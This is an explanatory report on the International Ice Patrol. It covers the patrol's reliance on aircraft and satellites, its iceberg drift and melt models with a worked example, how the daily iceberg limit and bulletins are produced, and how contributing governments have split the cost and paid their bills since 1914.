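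The patrol still wants aircraft for several more years, though it expects satellites to take over more of the work gradually as detailed images become easier to obtain. Because it wants its aircraft back, it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of satellites, but the lack of growlers in the satellite record and the few icebergs that it could safely remove also support its case. The test was fairly easy too, because 2025 was near the bottom of the moderate class. In a severe year, analysts would have to follow several times as many icebergs with the same satellites.

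### Relying on one country's aircraft

The cancellations show a weakness in how governments share the service. Contributing governments help pay for the patrol, but the Coast Guard decides where its aircraft go. In 2024 it needed them for operations in Haiti as well as for migrants and the stranded cutter. A government can reasonably put its own urgent missions first, but ships from many other countries would then bear part of the risk. An allocation of 500 hours did not prevent cancellations in either year.

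The patrol depended less on the United States in 2025 than its organisation suggests. Its main satellite images came from Canada and Europe, and Canada paid for the flights that followed its search plans. American staff combined this information and published every bulletin on time. The service kept going because several countries had equipment that could find ice, but it had no substitute for a radar aircraft that could search the edge of the ice thoroughly at short notice.

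Buying aircraft solely for the patrol would be an expensive solution. They would have little to do from October to December, and even during the season the need for flights is hard to predict. In 2021 the patrol flew 293 hours, although only one iceberg crossed into the shipping lanes all year. Sharing the Coast Guard's fleet avoids most of that idle time. A standing arrangement for extra Canadian or commercial flights would probably be a cheaper backup, provided the crews followed the patrol's search plans and someone had agreed in advance to pay. The ten flights in 2025 suggest that this is practical, but they were too few to show whether it could cover a whole season.

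The patrol hoped to resume its own flights in 2026, depending on how the United States allocated its aircraft. Johnson wrote in January 2026 that the HC-130 carries out the ice patrol, but he was describing the aircraft's general role and gave no flying plans for the season. In May, Narcity reported a satellite tally almost twice the average for the time of year, which suggests that there was plenty of ice to search for. In September 2026, before the patrol's year had finished, the latest annual report on the U.S. Coast Guard's list was for 2025. The next report should show how many hours the patrol's aircraft flew.

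## How sightings become a daily warning

A sighting goes out of date quickly because icebergs drift and melt. An iceberg drifting at half a knot covers 12 nautical miles in a day, and the patrol may not see it again for a week or more. Each day, staff therefore estimate where every known iceberg will be at the next midnight and draw the limit around those estimates.

Suppose the crew of a cargo ship sees a 60-metre-long iceberg at 46° North, 47° West at 00:00 UTC on Monday and reports it. Monday's bulletin gives the iceberg limit for 00:00 UTC on Tuesday, so staff have to estimate where the iceberg will be 24 hours after the sighting.

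### Matching the report to known icebergs

Besides the position and time that SOLAS requires, the International Ice Patrol (2023) asks crews for the visibility, the iceberg's length at the waterline, whether it has a flat top, and whether they found it by eye or on radar. Ships can send their report by satellite for free. Staff put it into a standard format and enter it in the IceBerg Analysis and Prediction System (BAPS), the software that runs the patrol's drift and melt models. They processed 1,756 of these standard messages in 2025, up from 968 in 2024.

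The duty officer then checks whether the iceberg is already in the database. If the model has predicted a similar iceberg close by, the officer treats the report as a new sighting of that one and updates its position. Otherwise the officer adds a new iceberg. When several sources report the same ice at about the same time, staff keep the latest position from the most complete report. In 2025 the International Ice Patrol made 7,563 entries in this way, of which 2,413 added new icebergs and the rest updated known ones.

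If the officer wrongly matches two icebergs as one, the second drops out of the database while it is still afloat. Mistaking one iceberg for two leaves the old entry drifting in the model with no real iceberg behind it, which may set the limit too far out.

### The drift model

The drift model applies Newton's second law to each iceberg. An iceberg's mass, m, multiplied by its acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it. If V is its velocity and t is time, a full version of the equation is:

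m · dV/dt = water drag + air drag + Coriolis force + wave force + slope force

| Force | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Water drag | ½ρCAu², using the values for water | with the water's motion relative to the iceberg |
| Air drag | ½ρCAu², using the values for air | with the wind's motion relative to the iceberg |
| Coriolis force, from the Earth's rotation | m·f·V | to the right of the iceberg's motion |
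| Wave force | grows with the iceberg's length and the square of the wave height | the way the waves travel |
| Sea-surface slope | m·g·s | downhill |

In the two drag terms, ρ is the density of the water or air, C is a drag coefficient that depends on the iceberg's shape, A is the area that the water or air pushes against, and u is the speed of the water or air relative to the iceberg. The Coriolis factor f depends on latitude and is about 0.0001 per second near the Grand Banks. In the last row, g is the acceleration due to gravity and s is the slope of the sea surface, which may rise only a few centimetres over many miles.

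That slight slope drives much of the Labrador Current. In a steady current, the Coriolis force balances the slope's push on the water. The two forces also balance for an iceberg that moves exactly with the current, so wind and waves account for most of the difference between the iceberg's path and the water's.

The patrol's drift model has not always included every term. *Risk Management Model of IIP Operations* (Armacost and Pet-Edwards, 1995) lists wind, current, position and size as inputs to the drift model, but mentions waves only as an input to the melt model. The drift model took the current from a data file for the Labrador Current, which staff adjusted with readings from drifting buoys. It gave all icebergs of the same shape and size class the same dimensions, although small icebergs range from 15 to 60 metres in length.

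The patrol and the Canadian Ice Service had shared a model since the early 1980s, according to the Coast Guard's journal Proceedings (2013). By 2013 the Canadians had developed a new one that used currents at several depths, and the two services were testing it. Including these currents should help because an iceberg can reach tens of metres below the surface, where the water may move differently.

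#### One day of drift

The current around the hypothetical iceberg flows south at half a knot, and a steady west wind blows at 20 knots. The current alone would carry the iceberg 12 nautical miles south in a day.

The wind also pushes the iceberg east through the water until water drag balances air drag. Seawater is about 820 times as dense as air. If an eighth of its side is above the surface, the water acts on seven times as much area as the wind does. With equal drag coefficients, the iceberg's speed through the water is the wind speed divided by the square root of 820 × 7, or about 76. That gives 0.26 knots, or 6 miles a day.

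For an iceberg this small, the Coriolis force on its movement through the water is only a few percent of the air drag, so the example can leave it out, along with the waves. At 00:00 UTC on Tuesday, the iceberg should be near 45°48′ North, 46°51′ West.

#### How the error grows

The patrol places an error circle around each iceberg's estimated position to allow for errors in the sighting and in the estimated drift. For illustration, the crew's original position might be 2 miles out, and the drift estimate might be wrong by 0.2 knots, which adds 4.8 miles a day. The total error therefore depends heavily on whether the errors repeat.

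| Days since the sighting | Radius if the error is the same every day | Typical radius if daily errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 miles | 5 miles |
| 5 | 26 miles | 11 miles |
| 10 | 50 miles | 15 miles |

A current that runs faster than the speed in the data file will push the iceberg the same way every day, as in the middle column. Errors in the wind forecast are more likely to change direction and partly cancel out. If the error repeats, the area an aircraft would have to search grows almost fifteenfold between the first and fifth days.

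### Melting and deletion

Waves cause most of the melting in open water. They wash relatively warm water against the iceberg and cut a notch at the waterline. The ice above the notch eventually loses its support and breaks off. The melt model estimates this erosion from the water temperature and the height and period of the waves, so it predicts that an iceberg will last much longer in a calm, cold sea than in a rough, warm one.

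Icebergs also melt underwater. Fresh meltwater is lighter than seawater, so it rises along the iceberg's sides and draws in warmer water to replace it. Water flowing past the iceberg also brings heat. Sunshine and warm air have a smaller effect on the part above the surface.

Armacost and Pet-Edwards note that the patrol's model did not account for large pieces breaking off icebergs, because scientists knew too little about how this happens and had no data on it. A real iceberg may therefore break up earlier than the model predicts, and the patrol then keeps it in the database longer than necessary. This errs on the side of caution, but the pieces can drift away as separate hazards that nobody is tracking.

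Staff can delete an iceberg that a thorough search fails to find, one that nobody has seen for more than 30 days, or one that the model has melted by the usual 125 or 150 percent. If the invented iceberg loses 3 metres of length a day, it will disappear after 20 days. Staff could delete it after 25 days under the 125 percent margin or after 30 days under the 150 percent margin. Under the 200 percent margin used in 2025, they would have kept it for 40 days if the 30-day limit had not applied.

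The margin is useful because crews often misjudge an iceberg's size. If the crew had reported the iceberg as 40 metres long, the model would have predicted that it would melt in just over 13 days. Under the 125 percent rule, staff could have deleted it after about 17 days, with some 10 metres of ice still afloat. Under the 150 percent rule, they would have kept it until day 20, about when the last of the ice would have melted.

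### Tests of the models

To test a drift model, researchers need a record of where an iceberg went. The Coast Guard fixed satellite-tracked buoys to icebergs in five of the years from 1977 to 1989, according to *International Ice Patrol Iceberg Drift Tracks, Version 1*, a data set from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. The buoys transmitted for between a week and two years. In 2003 the International Ice Patrol put a beacon on one iceberg, followed it for 13 days and compared its track with the model's prediction. A single track can reveal a fault in the model but isn't enough to estimate its typical error, because the winds and currents during those 13 days may have been unusually easy or hard to predict.

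Another study, *Accuracy Assessment of Iceberg Drift Models Over Short Time Scales*, compares two models by measuring the distance between predicted and actual positions at each stage of a forecast. It averages these errors over a group of similar icebergs off eastern Canada. The partly statistical model was more accurate for the first 16 to 30 hours. Models that calculate forces are at a disadvantage because they rely on rough assumptions about each iceberg's shape and drag.

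This finding matters most for icebergs that someone has just seen, like the invented one on its first day, but the patrol often has to project positions much further ahead. Armacost, Jacob and colleagues (1995) report in *Analysis of Current Operations of the International Ice Patrol* that in the mid-1990s the patrol's aircraft could search a given area only about once every two weeks. They considered the drift and melt models "conceptually sound", but warned that the weather data and iceberg sizes fed into them could contain large errors. Having the models was also a major argument for flying less often. Fewer flights make these errors more serious, because the models run for longer without a correction.

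Armacost and Pet-Edwards proposed a Monte Carlo simulation to find out how such errors affected the published limit, because earlier work on the two models had convinced them that no simple formula would do. In this method, a computer runs the models many times with slightly different winds, currents and iceberg sizes. If the resulting limits lay close together, the patrol could be fairly confident in the published limit. If they were widely spread, the patrol would know where it needed better data or a larger margin.

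Testing the model against the thousands of repeat sightings each year would probably understate its errors. Each repeat sighting gives a predicted and an actual position, but staff recognise an iceberg partly by finding it near its predicted position. If the prediction is far off, they will probably record the iceberg as a new one, and the model's worst errors will be missing from the comparison.

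### Drawing the iceberg limit

The limit must enclose the icebergs' estimated positions, with an allowance for error. On average, four icebergs determine its shape at any time, and the patrol's current procedure allows no more than seven.

If the invented iceberg were the farthest south, the limit on Tuesday would have to pass at least 7 miles south of it, at about 45°41′ North. If the current stayed the same and nobody saw the iceberg again, its estimated position on Saturday, five days after the sighting, would be 45°00′ North, and its error circle could reach 44°34′. The limit would then have moved 67 miles south in four days, 19 of those miles because the iceberg's position had become less certain.

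Icebergs that nobody has seen for a long time can strongly affect the limit. When staff think it is safer to keep an iceberg in the model for more than 30 days, they re-enter it in a special message. In 2024 these messages supplied less than 1 percent of the entries in the model but 5 percent of the limit-setting icebergs, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. In both 2024 and 2025, the limit reached its farthest point east while the patrol was estimating the whole line without enough recent searches. Both dates fell in spring, when icebergs normally spread farthest, so the lack of searches was probably only part of the reason.

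The patrol also requires the limit to enclose the edge of the sea ice. In past years, searchers missed icebergs hidden in sea ice, and the icebergs later broke free and drifted outside the published limit.

#### Too tight or too wide

The patrol has to weigh the danger of setting the limit too tight against the extra distance ships sail when it is too wide. Ships near the limit normally pass just south of it to keep their voyage short, according to the U.S. National Ice Center, so many of them will change course if the patrol moves it.

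A safety margin adds the most distance to a voyage when the ice already extends far into the shipping lanes. A ship on a straight 600-mile leg that has to pass 30 miles to one side of the midpoint sails only 3 miles farther, or nine minutes at 20 knots. But if the iceberg limit already forces the ship 100 miles to one side, moving the limit another 30 miles adds 21 miles, or more than an hour.

A collision could do far more harm than an extra hour's steaming, so it makes sense for the patrol to err toward a wider margin. But if the margin is too wide, captains who repeatedly follow the line and see no ice may start to cut inside it, and the extra distance would not protect them. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a captain who takes the risk and meets no iceberg has little reason to report it.

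The margin is partly a policy choice. According to Armacost and Pet-Edwards, the patrol decides how large the error circle is, how much an iceberg must melt before it is deleted, and how many lines are used to draw the limit. Better science can improve estimates of how likely an iceberg is to lie outside a given limit, but someone still has to decide what chance is acceptable.

### The bulletin and chart

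The daily text bulletin, NAIS-10, gives the iceberg limit as points of latitude and longitude that a navigator can join on the ship's own chart. The published chart, NAIS-65, shows the same limit and the estimated number of icebergs in each one-degree square of latitude and longitude. Both give the date, type and coverage of the latest searches, so a navigator can see how much of the limit comes from recent observation.

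Staff release them between 18:30 and 21:30 UTC, and they apply to 00:00 the next day. Ships can receive them in several ways, and the International Ice Patrol gave these times for 2023:

| Method | Product | Times (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyNET, a satellite text service | Bulletin | 10:00 and 22:00 |
| NAVTEX, a radio text service for coastal waters | Bulletin | 18:20 in winter, 22:20 in summer |
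| SITOR, long-range radio text | Bulletin | from 01:40 and 16:30 |
| Radiofax from the United States | Chart | 04:38, 10:39, 16:00 and 22:39 |
| Radiofax from Germany | Chart | 09:30 and 21:00 |
| Radiofax from Canada | Chart | 17:41 |
| Websites | Both | by 22:00 |

Ships without a good internet connection can receive the warning from the radio broadcasts. Others can use the U.S. Coast Guard's product page, which offers a daily email and map files of the limit.

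A navigator also has to consider the age of the information. A ship that receives the chart at 16:00 normally gets a limit drawn for midnight, 16 hours earlier. An iceberg moving at half a knot will have drifted 8 miles since then. At 20 knots, a ship from the English Channel takes about four days to reach the Grand Banks, so its navigator can plan a route on departure and adjust it as each new limit arrives. A small course change several hundred miles from the ice adds much less distance than a sharp turn close to it.

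The patrol strongly discourages ships from using its products alone to steer among icebergs inside the limit. The numbers on the chart only show how crowded each square is, and a square near the Grand Banks covers about 2,500 square nautical miles. Even outside the limit, crews should keep watch by eye and with radar, because the patrol can't guarantee that it has found every iceberg. A ship's radar can also miss icebergs, especially in rough seas.

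For crews that have to work inside the iceberg limit, the patrol produces an experimental chart that sorts areas into isolated, few or many icebergs. In 2024 it made nine for a Portuguese submarine testing its ability to operate under ice in Baffin Bay, and 22 for American, Canadian and Danish ships on a joint exercise. None of the crews had useful experience working near icebergs. Nobody requested a special chart in 2025. The original method counted overlapping error circles, so a few icebergs with very uncertain positions could make an area look crowded. An intern at the patrol developed a version that shows the number of icebergs in each square instead.

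### When an iceberg appears outside the limit

When someone reports an iceberg or an unidentified radar target outside the limit, the duty officer acts before the next bulletin. The officer usually starts by contacting a Canadian Coast Guard radio centre at Port aux Basques, Newfoundland, which issues a navigational warning by NAVTEX. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then repeats the warning by satellite to ships farther out.

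The patrol also redraws the limit, immediately if the report arrives during its watch (12:00 to 00:00 UTC) and otherwise by 14:00 UTC that day. A report that arrives just after midnight could wait almost 14 hours for a new chart, so the urgent warning is important.

The Canadian Coast Guard reported the only two recorded cases in the 2024 and 2025 seasons. The March 2024 iceberg was about 65 miles north of St. John's, well away from the usual routes between Europe and New York. The February 2025 report arrived while staff were preparing the daily products, so they included the iceberg in those instead of issuing a separate revision.

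Armacost and colleagues mention the much more worrying discovery, in the 1990s, of a very large flat-topped iceberg well outside the limit. If searchers could miss one that large, they could also miss smaller ones. The drift model could not have prevented the oversight, because it only predicts the movement of icebergs that someone has already entered.

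## How the bill is divided

Governments have used three successive rules to divide the cost of the patrol. In 1914 they assigned each country a fixed percentage. From the 1955 ice season, each contributing government paid according to its ships' share of the contributors' combined tonnage. Since the 2002 season, each has paid according to its ships' share of all the tonnage passing through the area, including that of ships whose governments pay nothing. This last change moved the cost of serving those ships from the contributors as a group to the United States.

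### Fixed percentages

According to Khan, the 1914 convention assigned 30 percent of the cost to Britain, 15 percent each to France, Germany and the United States, and 2 percent each to Austria-Hungary, Canada, Denmark and Russia. That leaves 17 percent for other countries.

A British minister's answer to Parliament, in Hansard's *North Atlantic Ice Patrol*, shows that around 1930 eleven countries were paying fractional percentages, such as 31 6/24 for Britain. Multiplying each figure by 24/25 removes the fractions, returns Britain to 30 percent and brings the total to 96. The missing 4 percent matches the combined shares of Russia and Austria-Hungary, which no longer existed. The remaining countries had evidently scaled up their shares to cover the whole cost.

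The first column below combines Khan's figures with the shares from this calculation for Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The column adds up to 100, and the countries that ratified in time account for 39 percent, which matches the total Khan gives.

| Percent of the cost | 1914 convention | Paid around 1930 | 1929 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 30 | 31.25 | 40 |
| United States | 15 | 20.83 | 18 |
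| France | 15 | 15.63 | 6 |
| Germany | 15 | 10.42 | 10 |
| Belgium | 4 | 4.17 | 2 |
| Italy | 4 | 4.17 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 4.17 | 5 |
| Norway | 3 | 3.13 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Denmark | 2 | 2.08 | 2 |
| Sweden | 2 | 2.08 | 2 |
| Russia, later the Soviet Union | 2 | – | 1 |
| Austria-Hungary | 2 | – | – |
| Japan | – | – | 1 |
| Spain | – | – | 1 |

This also helps to explain why sources disagree about how many countries took part. Khan refers to eleven parties in 1914, while the U.S. Coast Guard counts thirteen signatories. The trade journal Marine Review (1929) names the thirteen signatories, which include Spain, which had no share of the cost, but not Canada, which had one. There were therefore also thirteen shares. Khan's figure of eleven matches the number of countries still paying around 1930.

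The convention never entered into force, yet the minister cited its Article 7 as the basis for Britain's payments. He told Parliament that the proportions reflected how far each country was "interested in the shipping in the North Atlantic", a principle that does not specify how to calculate each share. The patrol cost £35,211 in 1928, and Britain paid £11,003, about £440 more than its original 30 percent. Britain was due to pay £1,500 more in 1930 because the patrol had begun using three ships instead of two.

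Fixed shares soon stop matching the ships that use the service. Before 1930, Germany's share had fallen by five percentage points and the American share had risen by five, probably because Germany gave up much of its merchant fleet after the First World War. The 1929 convention, reproduced in the New Zealand Gazette's *International Maritime Agreements*, cut France's share from 15 to 6 percent and raised Britain's to 40. A government that wanted a different percentage had to raise the matter with all the other governments, who were to settle it "in accordance with their mutual interests".

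After the Second World War, governments took nearly two years to revise the 1929 percentages, through an exchange of diplomatic notes that ran from September 1948 to July 1950, according to the U.S. State Department's *Multilateral interim arrangement on financing the North Atlantic Ice Patrol*. Five years later they gave up fixed percentages.

### The 1956 Agreement

Eleven governments signed a new agreement in Washington between January and July 1956 and applied it to the previous year's ice season. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement regarding the Financial Support of the North Atlantic Ice Patrol* (1956) sets out a rule that officials could recalculate every year without any negotiation:

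contribution = cost × the government's tonnage ÷ the tonnage of all contributing governments

Shares are based on the tonnage of ships passing through the guarded area during the ice season. The contributors' shares always add up to 100 percent, so they cover the whole cost no matter how many other ships use the service. The countries paying around 1930 had similarly taken over the shares of Austria-Hungary and Russia.

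The rule gave every contributor a reason to want more members, since each new one reduced the others' bills. If a country outside the agreement benefited "in an appreciable degree", the United States had to tell the other parties and, unless one of them objected, invite that country to join. Nine more countries joined by 1975, starting with Spain, Yugoslavia, Liberia and West Germany in 1958.

#### Which voyages count

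The agreement lists four groups of routes, all of which start or end at a port in Canada or the United States. Most of the traffic runs between the Atlantic coast of either country, or the American Gulf coast, and ports in Europe, Asia or Africa reached through the Strait of Gibraltar or north of it. Voyages from New York to Rotterdam and from Houston to Singapore by way of Suez count, but one from Houston to Lagos does not, because the ship reaches Africa south of Gibraltar. The other routes pass Cape Race, at the southeastern corner of Newfoundland, on the way to or from Canadian ports farther north.

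A transatlantic voyage is exempt if the ship passes south of the "extreme limits of ice of all types". This is a fixed line on a chart, unlike the iceberg limit, which the patrol redraws every day. In the 2002 rules, the line reaches as far south as 37°41′ North, about 240 nautical miles south of where the Titanic sank. Most ships that steer around the daily iceberg limit therefore still count towards their government's bill, which is reasonable, since they have used the warning.

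Officials start with American and Canadian customs records and presume that all the tonnage using the relevant ports went through the patrol's area, without checking each ship's course (Armacost, 1995, *Cost Reimbursement for USCG International Ice Patrol Activities*). A government that disagrees has to prove its case voyage by voyage. Under the 1956 Agreement, it had until 15 October to send the United States each ship's name and tonnage, the foreign port and date, and the northernmost position the ship reached between 37° and 61° West.

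Exceptions removed just over 3 percent of the recorded tonnage between 1987 and 1992, but they mattered a great deal to some countries. In 1987 Yugoslavia had 3.6 million GRT on record and obtained exceptions for half of it, which cut its bill from about $74,000 to $37,218. The total cost stayed the same, so the other contributors made up the difference.

Armacost records 6.0 million GRT in exceptions for 1987, all of it belonging to nine contributing governments. Non-contributors had no bill to reduce, so they had no reason to collect the evidence for an exception. Their tonnage figures therefore probably include some ships that never came near the ice.

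#### From the season to the bill

Contributing governments received their bills long after the ice season ended. The Coast Guard reported its costs in December or January, but the customs data took much longer. The US Bureau of the Census combined the two and worked out each government's share. According to Armacost, the tonnage figures for 1991 did not reach the State Department until April 1994, almost three years after that season ended. The department then sent each government a diplomatic note, and most governments put the amount in their next budget.

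Calculating the bills annually also made them erratic. The patrol's cost almost doubled between 1990 and 1991, from $1.68 million to $3.30 million, because heavy ice lengthened the season. A government's tonnage could change just as quickly. The total cost hardly changed between 1991 and 1992, but Poland's bill rose from $84,236 to $224,334 because more than twice as much Polish tonnage passed through the area.

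### The 2002 formula

The current rule stands in an appendix to SOLAS Chapter V, in the text from IMO. A contributing government's tonnage still goes above the line, but the figure below it is now the tonnage "of all ships that passed through the region". Every figure is an average over the previous three years:

contribution = average cost × the government's average tonnage ÷ the average tonnage of all ships

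The averages smooth out the jumps of the older system. A sudden rise like Poland's would now take three years to be fully reflected in the bill, as would the cost of a severe ice season.

In 1992 the contributors shared only what the US Coast Guard had spent. The 2002 rules also count the Canadian government's costs, and they cover "maintaining, administering and operating" the patrol, including sending out its warnings. They do not provide for passing part of the contributions on to Canada.

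The list of routes and the exemption for ships that keep south of the extreme ice limit remain the same, but the rules leave out the procedure for claiming the exemption, including the October deadline. A government that wants to reduce or end its contribution must give notice at least six months before 1 September, a date kept from 1929, and remains responsible for its current contribution until then.

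### The 1992 bill under both rules

Armacost's figures for 1992 show how much a government's share depends on the total tonnage used as the divisor. The patrol cost the Coast Guard $3,318,800 that year. Ships of the nineteen contributing governments made up 76,871,985 of the 144,754,915 GRT of traffic. Norway had the most contributing tonnage, with 11,944,383 GRT.

Under the 1956 Agreement, Norway's share was its ships' tonnage divided by the tonnage of all contributors' ships (11,944,383 ÷ 76,871,985), or 15.5 percent, and its bill was $515,676. If the divisor had been the tonnage of all ships, Norway's share would have been 8.3 percent and its bill about $273,850. Every other foreign contributor's bill would also have fallen by 47 percent, because non-contributors' ships made up 47 percent of the traffic.

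| Share of the 1992 cost | Divided by contributors' tonnage | Divided by all tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | $515,676 | $273,850 |
| Greece | $466,871 | $247,930 |
| Panama | $445,203 | $236,420 |
| United Kingdom | $336,706 | $178,810 |
| All eighteen foreign contributors | $2,864,009 | $1,520,930 |
| Left with the United States | $454,791 | $1,797,870 |

The American share of the cost would have almost quadrupled, from 14 to 54 percent. Only about $241,500 of that $1.8 million relates to American ships. The other $1.56 million is the cost of serving ships whose governments did not contribute.

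In 1992, contributors paid 4.3 cents for each gross register ton that passed through the area. Of this, 2.3 cents covered the average cost of the service and 2 cents subsidized non-contributors. A 30,000-ton ship added about $1,300 to its government's bill with each crossing and would have added about $690 under the later rule.

This comparison is simplified because it uses a single year and leaves out Canada's costs. With averages for 1990 to 1992, Norway's bill would be about $236,000, mainly because 1990 was a cheap season. Including Canada's costs would add about 8 cents for every dollar Canada spent. But those costs would have had to reach 88 percent of the American costs before foreign contributors were worse off than under the old rule. That seems unlikely, since the United States manages the service and, at the time, supplied most of its aircraft.

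### Does one government's withdrawal raise the others' bills?

Khan argues that when a government reduces or ends its contribution, the burden on the remaining states "inevitably" increases. He thinks this creates a sense of solidarity that discourages governments from leaving and has kept the group stable.

Under the 1956 Agreement, a contributor's departure raised the shares of those that remained. If Norway had left before the 1992 bills went out, its tonnage would have been dropped from the total used to calculate each share. Greece would then have owed about $552,800 instead of $466,871, an increase of 18 percent, even if no more Greek ships had passed through the ice region. Liberia's withdrawal in 1990 was a recent example of a contributor leaving.

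But Khan is writing about the 2002 rules, under which the claim holds only for the United States. Norwegian ships would still count among "all ships" if Norway stopped paying, so Greece would still owe about $247,930. The United States would receive $273,850 less. Other governments might suffer indirectly if the United States then cut back the service, but their bills would not rise.

An apparent clerical error in 1987 illustrates the same point. The official figures credit Lebanon with 18.8 million GRT that year, more than any other country, and with none in the next five years. Liberia's recorded tonnage rose from 6.6 million GRT in 1987 to 24.9 million in 1988. Somebody almost certainly entered most of Liberia's ships under Lebanon, which was not a contributor. If so, Liberia's bill should have been about $437,000 instead of $139,870, and every other contributor was charged 23 percent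 too much, which for Britain was roughly $42,000. Under the 2002 rule, the same mistake would have reduced Liberia's bill without changing Britain's, because the total for all ships would have stayed the same.

The rule also affects how much governments gain from bringing in new members. Armacost calculated that if the thirteen largest non-contributors had joined in 1992, the existing contributors' bills would have fallen to 55 percent of what they were. Today new members would not lower those bills, so a government such as Norway no longer has a direct financial reason to persuade others to pay. The United States has to do the persuading, largely for its own benefit.

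### Why governments changed the rule

The change would base each country's contribution on how much it used the service, instead of on how its fleet compared with those of the other parties. *Regeringens proposition till Riksdagen om godkännande av upphävandet av överenskommelsen* (2002), the Finnish government bill asking parliament to approve the change, gives this as one reason for it.

This is easy to defend in principle. A Finnish ship gets the same warning whether or not the Bahamas pays, so there is little reason for Finland's bill to depend on the Bahamas. The old rule also penalised contributors when shipowners moved to other flags. If a Greek owner re-registered a tanker in Cyprus, which did not contribute, the remaining contributors had to cover its share even though the traffic was the same.

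Finland had a more immediate reason to approve. It had been paying €10,000 to €15,000 a year. According to the bill, this would fall further, on top of the savings from having fewer Finnish ships in the area. Other foreign contributors could expect similar savings.

Why the United States accepted a rule that left it with a much larger share of the cost is less clear. It may have wanted to keep the remaining contributors from leaving, although the Finnish bill contains no evidence of this. There is also a reasonable case for the United States paying more than its own fleet's share, because all the routes that count begin or end in North America, and a Bahamian ship on one of them is usually carrying American or Canadian trade. But the ship is also carrying the trade of the country at the other end, and European importers pay nothing under the formula for cargo that arrives under a non-contributor's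 flag.

#### The overlap with the old agreement

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the new text in December 2000. It took effect on 1 July 2002, the last day of that year's ice season, although the rules were supposed to apply from the start of the season. The Finnish government explained that the parties also had to end the 1956 Agreement. Withdrawing under its own clause would have taken too long, so they planned to end it by unanimous consent before July.

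They seem not to have managed this. A later list of the parties, *Agreement Regarding Financial Support of the North Atlantic Ice Patrol* (2004), still shows sixteen governments bound by the old agreement in September of that year. The Netherlands had left that month, after giving notice in November 2003. It continued to contribute to the patrol, so it was probably ending an obsolete obligation, not trying to avoid payment. The later SOLAS rules would normally take priority between countries bound by both, so the overlap may have had little practical effect.

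### The contributing governments

The Netherlands and the other sixteen make up the U.S. Coast Guard's list of contributors for 2007:

- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- Canada, Japan, Panama and the United States

Liberia and Israel, which joined the 1956 Agreement and later withdrew, are not on the list. Yugoslavia, which broke up in the 1990s, is also missing.

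Khan likewise gives the number of contributors as seventeen, but names only sixteen, citing the patrol's annual report for 2011. Denmark is missing from his list. It may have stopped contributing between 2007 and 2011, or someone may have left it out by mistake. Under the 1956 Agreement, the other contributors would have had a financial reason to find out which. On the 1992 figures, with all ships counted, Denmark's absence would cost the United States about $75,000 and the others nothing.

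## Unpaid bills and states that do not contribute

In the year or so before spring 1995, the State Department sent Norway two bills for the ice patrol, $506,119 for the 1991 season and $515,676 for 1992. The bill for 1990 had been $209,460. Norway had paid for every season from 1985 to 1990, but when Armacost compiled the payment record that spring, it had paid neither of the new bills. It was probably paying late rather than refusing to pay, since it suddenly had to find a million dollars in its budget. The record lists late payers like Norway alongside governments that had stopped paying for good, and it omits the many governments that never agreed to pay.

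### How a bill reached a foreign budget

Norway's 1992 bill covered ships that crossed the ice region between February and July of that year. The Census Bureau could not divide the cost until it had the customs data and the claims for exceptions, so the State Department received the results only in January 1995, thirty months after the season ended. If Norway then put the amount in its 1996 budget, it paid for some voyages almost four years after they took place.

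Data for the 1987 and 1988 seasons took about twenty months to reach the State Department, while data for 1991 took thirty-three. Armacost thought the work was speeding up again, since the 1993 figures were nearly ready. That meant governments that had just received bills for two seasons would soon receive a third, and he warned that the backlog could overwhelm their budgets.

Officials in Washington also had little reason to chase late payments. Foreign governments paid the US Treasury, so the Coast Guard bore the cost of the patrol and got nothing back. It did not receive an account of who had paid, and its officers disagreed about how well the system worked. The State Department sent the bills but did not run the patrol or keep the money.

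Since 2017, under the U.S. Code, the payments have gone to the Coast Guard instead, which gives the service a direct interest in collecting them.

It is less clear whether the delays persist. The 2002 rules base each contribution on the three previous seasons, so officials no longer have to wait for the current season's tonnage figures. They still need the previous season's figures, which would arrive too late if they came as slowly as in the early 1990s. The rules that Khan quotes also set no date for the yearly cost statement.

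### Who paid between 1985 and 1992

Ten governments paid in full for the five seasons from 1985 to 1989: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Greece, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Canada, Italy, Poland and Spain each left one season unpaid, and France left two. Canada helps to run the service, so its unpaid bill of $8,384 seems more likely to have been an oversight than a refusal.

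Armacost's totals for the money "collected" make the record look better than it was, because they include the share that the United States owed itself. For 1989, for example, he gives $1,470,843 collected out of $2,209,400. Without the American share of $254,314, foreign governments had paid $1,216,529 of the $1,955,086 they owed, or 62 percent. The same subtraction gives these figures for the other seasons:

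| Season | Owed by foreign governments | Paid by early 1995 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2,277,945 | $1,854,512 | 81% |
| 1986 | $1,342,362 | $738,072 or $1,308,435 | 55% or 97% |
| 1987 | $1,568,650 | $1,188,401 | 76% |
| 1988 | $1,679,622 | $844,734 or $969,708 | 50% or 58% |
| 1989 | $1,955,086 | $1,216,529 | 62% |

Two seasons each have two figures because Armacost's totals do not match his list of payments by country. The 1986 total leaves out Liberia and Panama, though the list shows both had paid in full. The 1988 total seems to include $124,967 from Italy, which the list shows as unpaid. Depending on which figures are right, foreign governments paid 66 to 74 percent of what they owed over the five seasons.

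The United States covered the rest. In 1989 it ended up paying $992,770, almost four times its own share.

#### Liberia and Panama

Two countries with very large merchant fleets owed most of the missing money. Liberia paid four-fifths of its 1985 bill and all of its 1986 bill, then nothing. Its unpaid bills for 1987 to 1990 came to about $1.41 million, and in 1989 it accounted for two-thirds of the shortfall.

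Liberia may have stopped paying because of political turmoil, which Armacost mentions. The State Department received the tonnage figures for 1987 in March 1989, so the payment would have fallen due at about the time civil war broke out in Liberia that December. The size of the bills doesn't explain why Liberia stopped. The first one it failed to pay was for only $139,870, less than a third of what it should have been, because of the apparent mix-up with Lebanon.

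Panama continued to pay, but irregularly. It paid nothing for 1985, its full bill for 1986, and then 20, 44 and 73 percent of its next three bills. Armacost did not know why. He estimates that Panama paid about two-thirds of each bill on average, which matches the record for 1986 to 1991 if every year counts equally. But Panama paid a smaller share of its larger bills, and it paid only 44 percent of the total it owed for 1985 to 1989.

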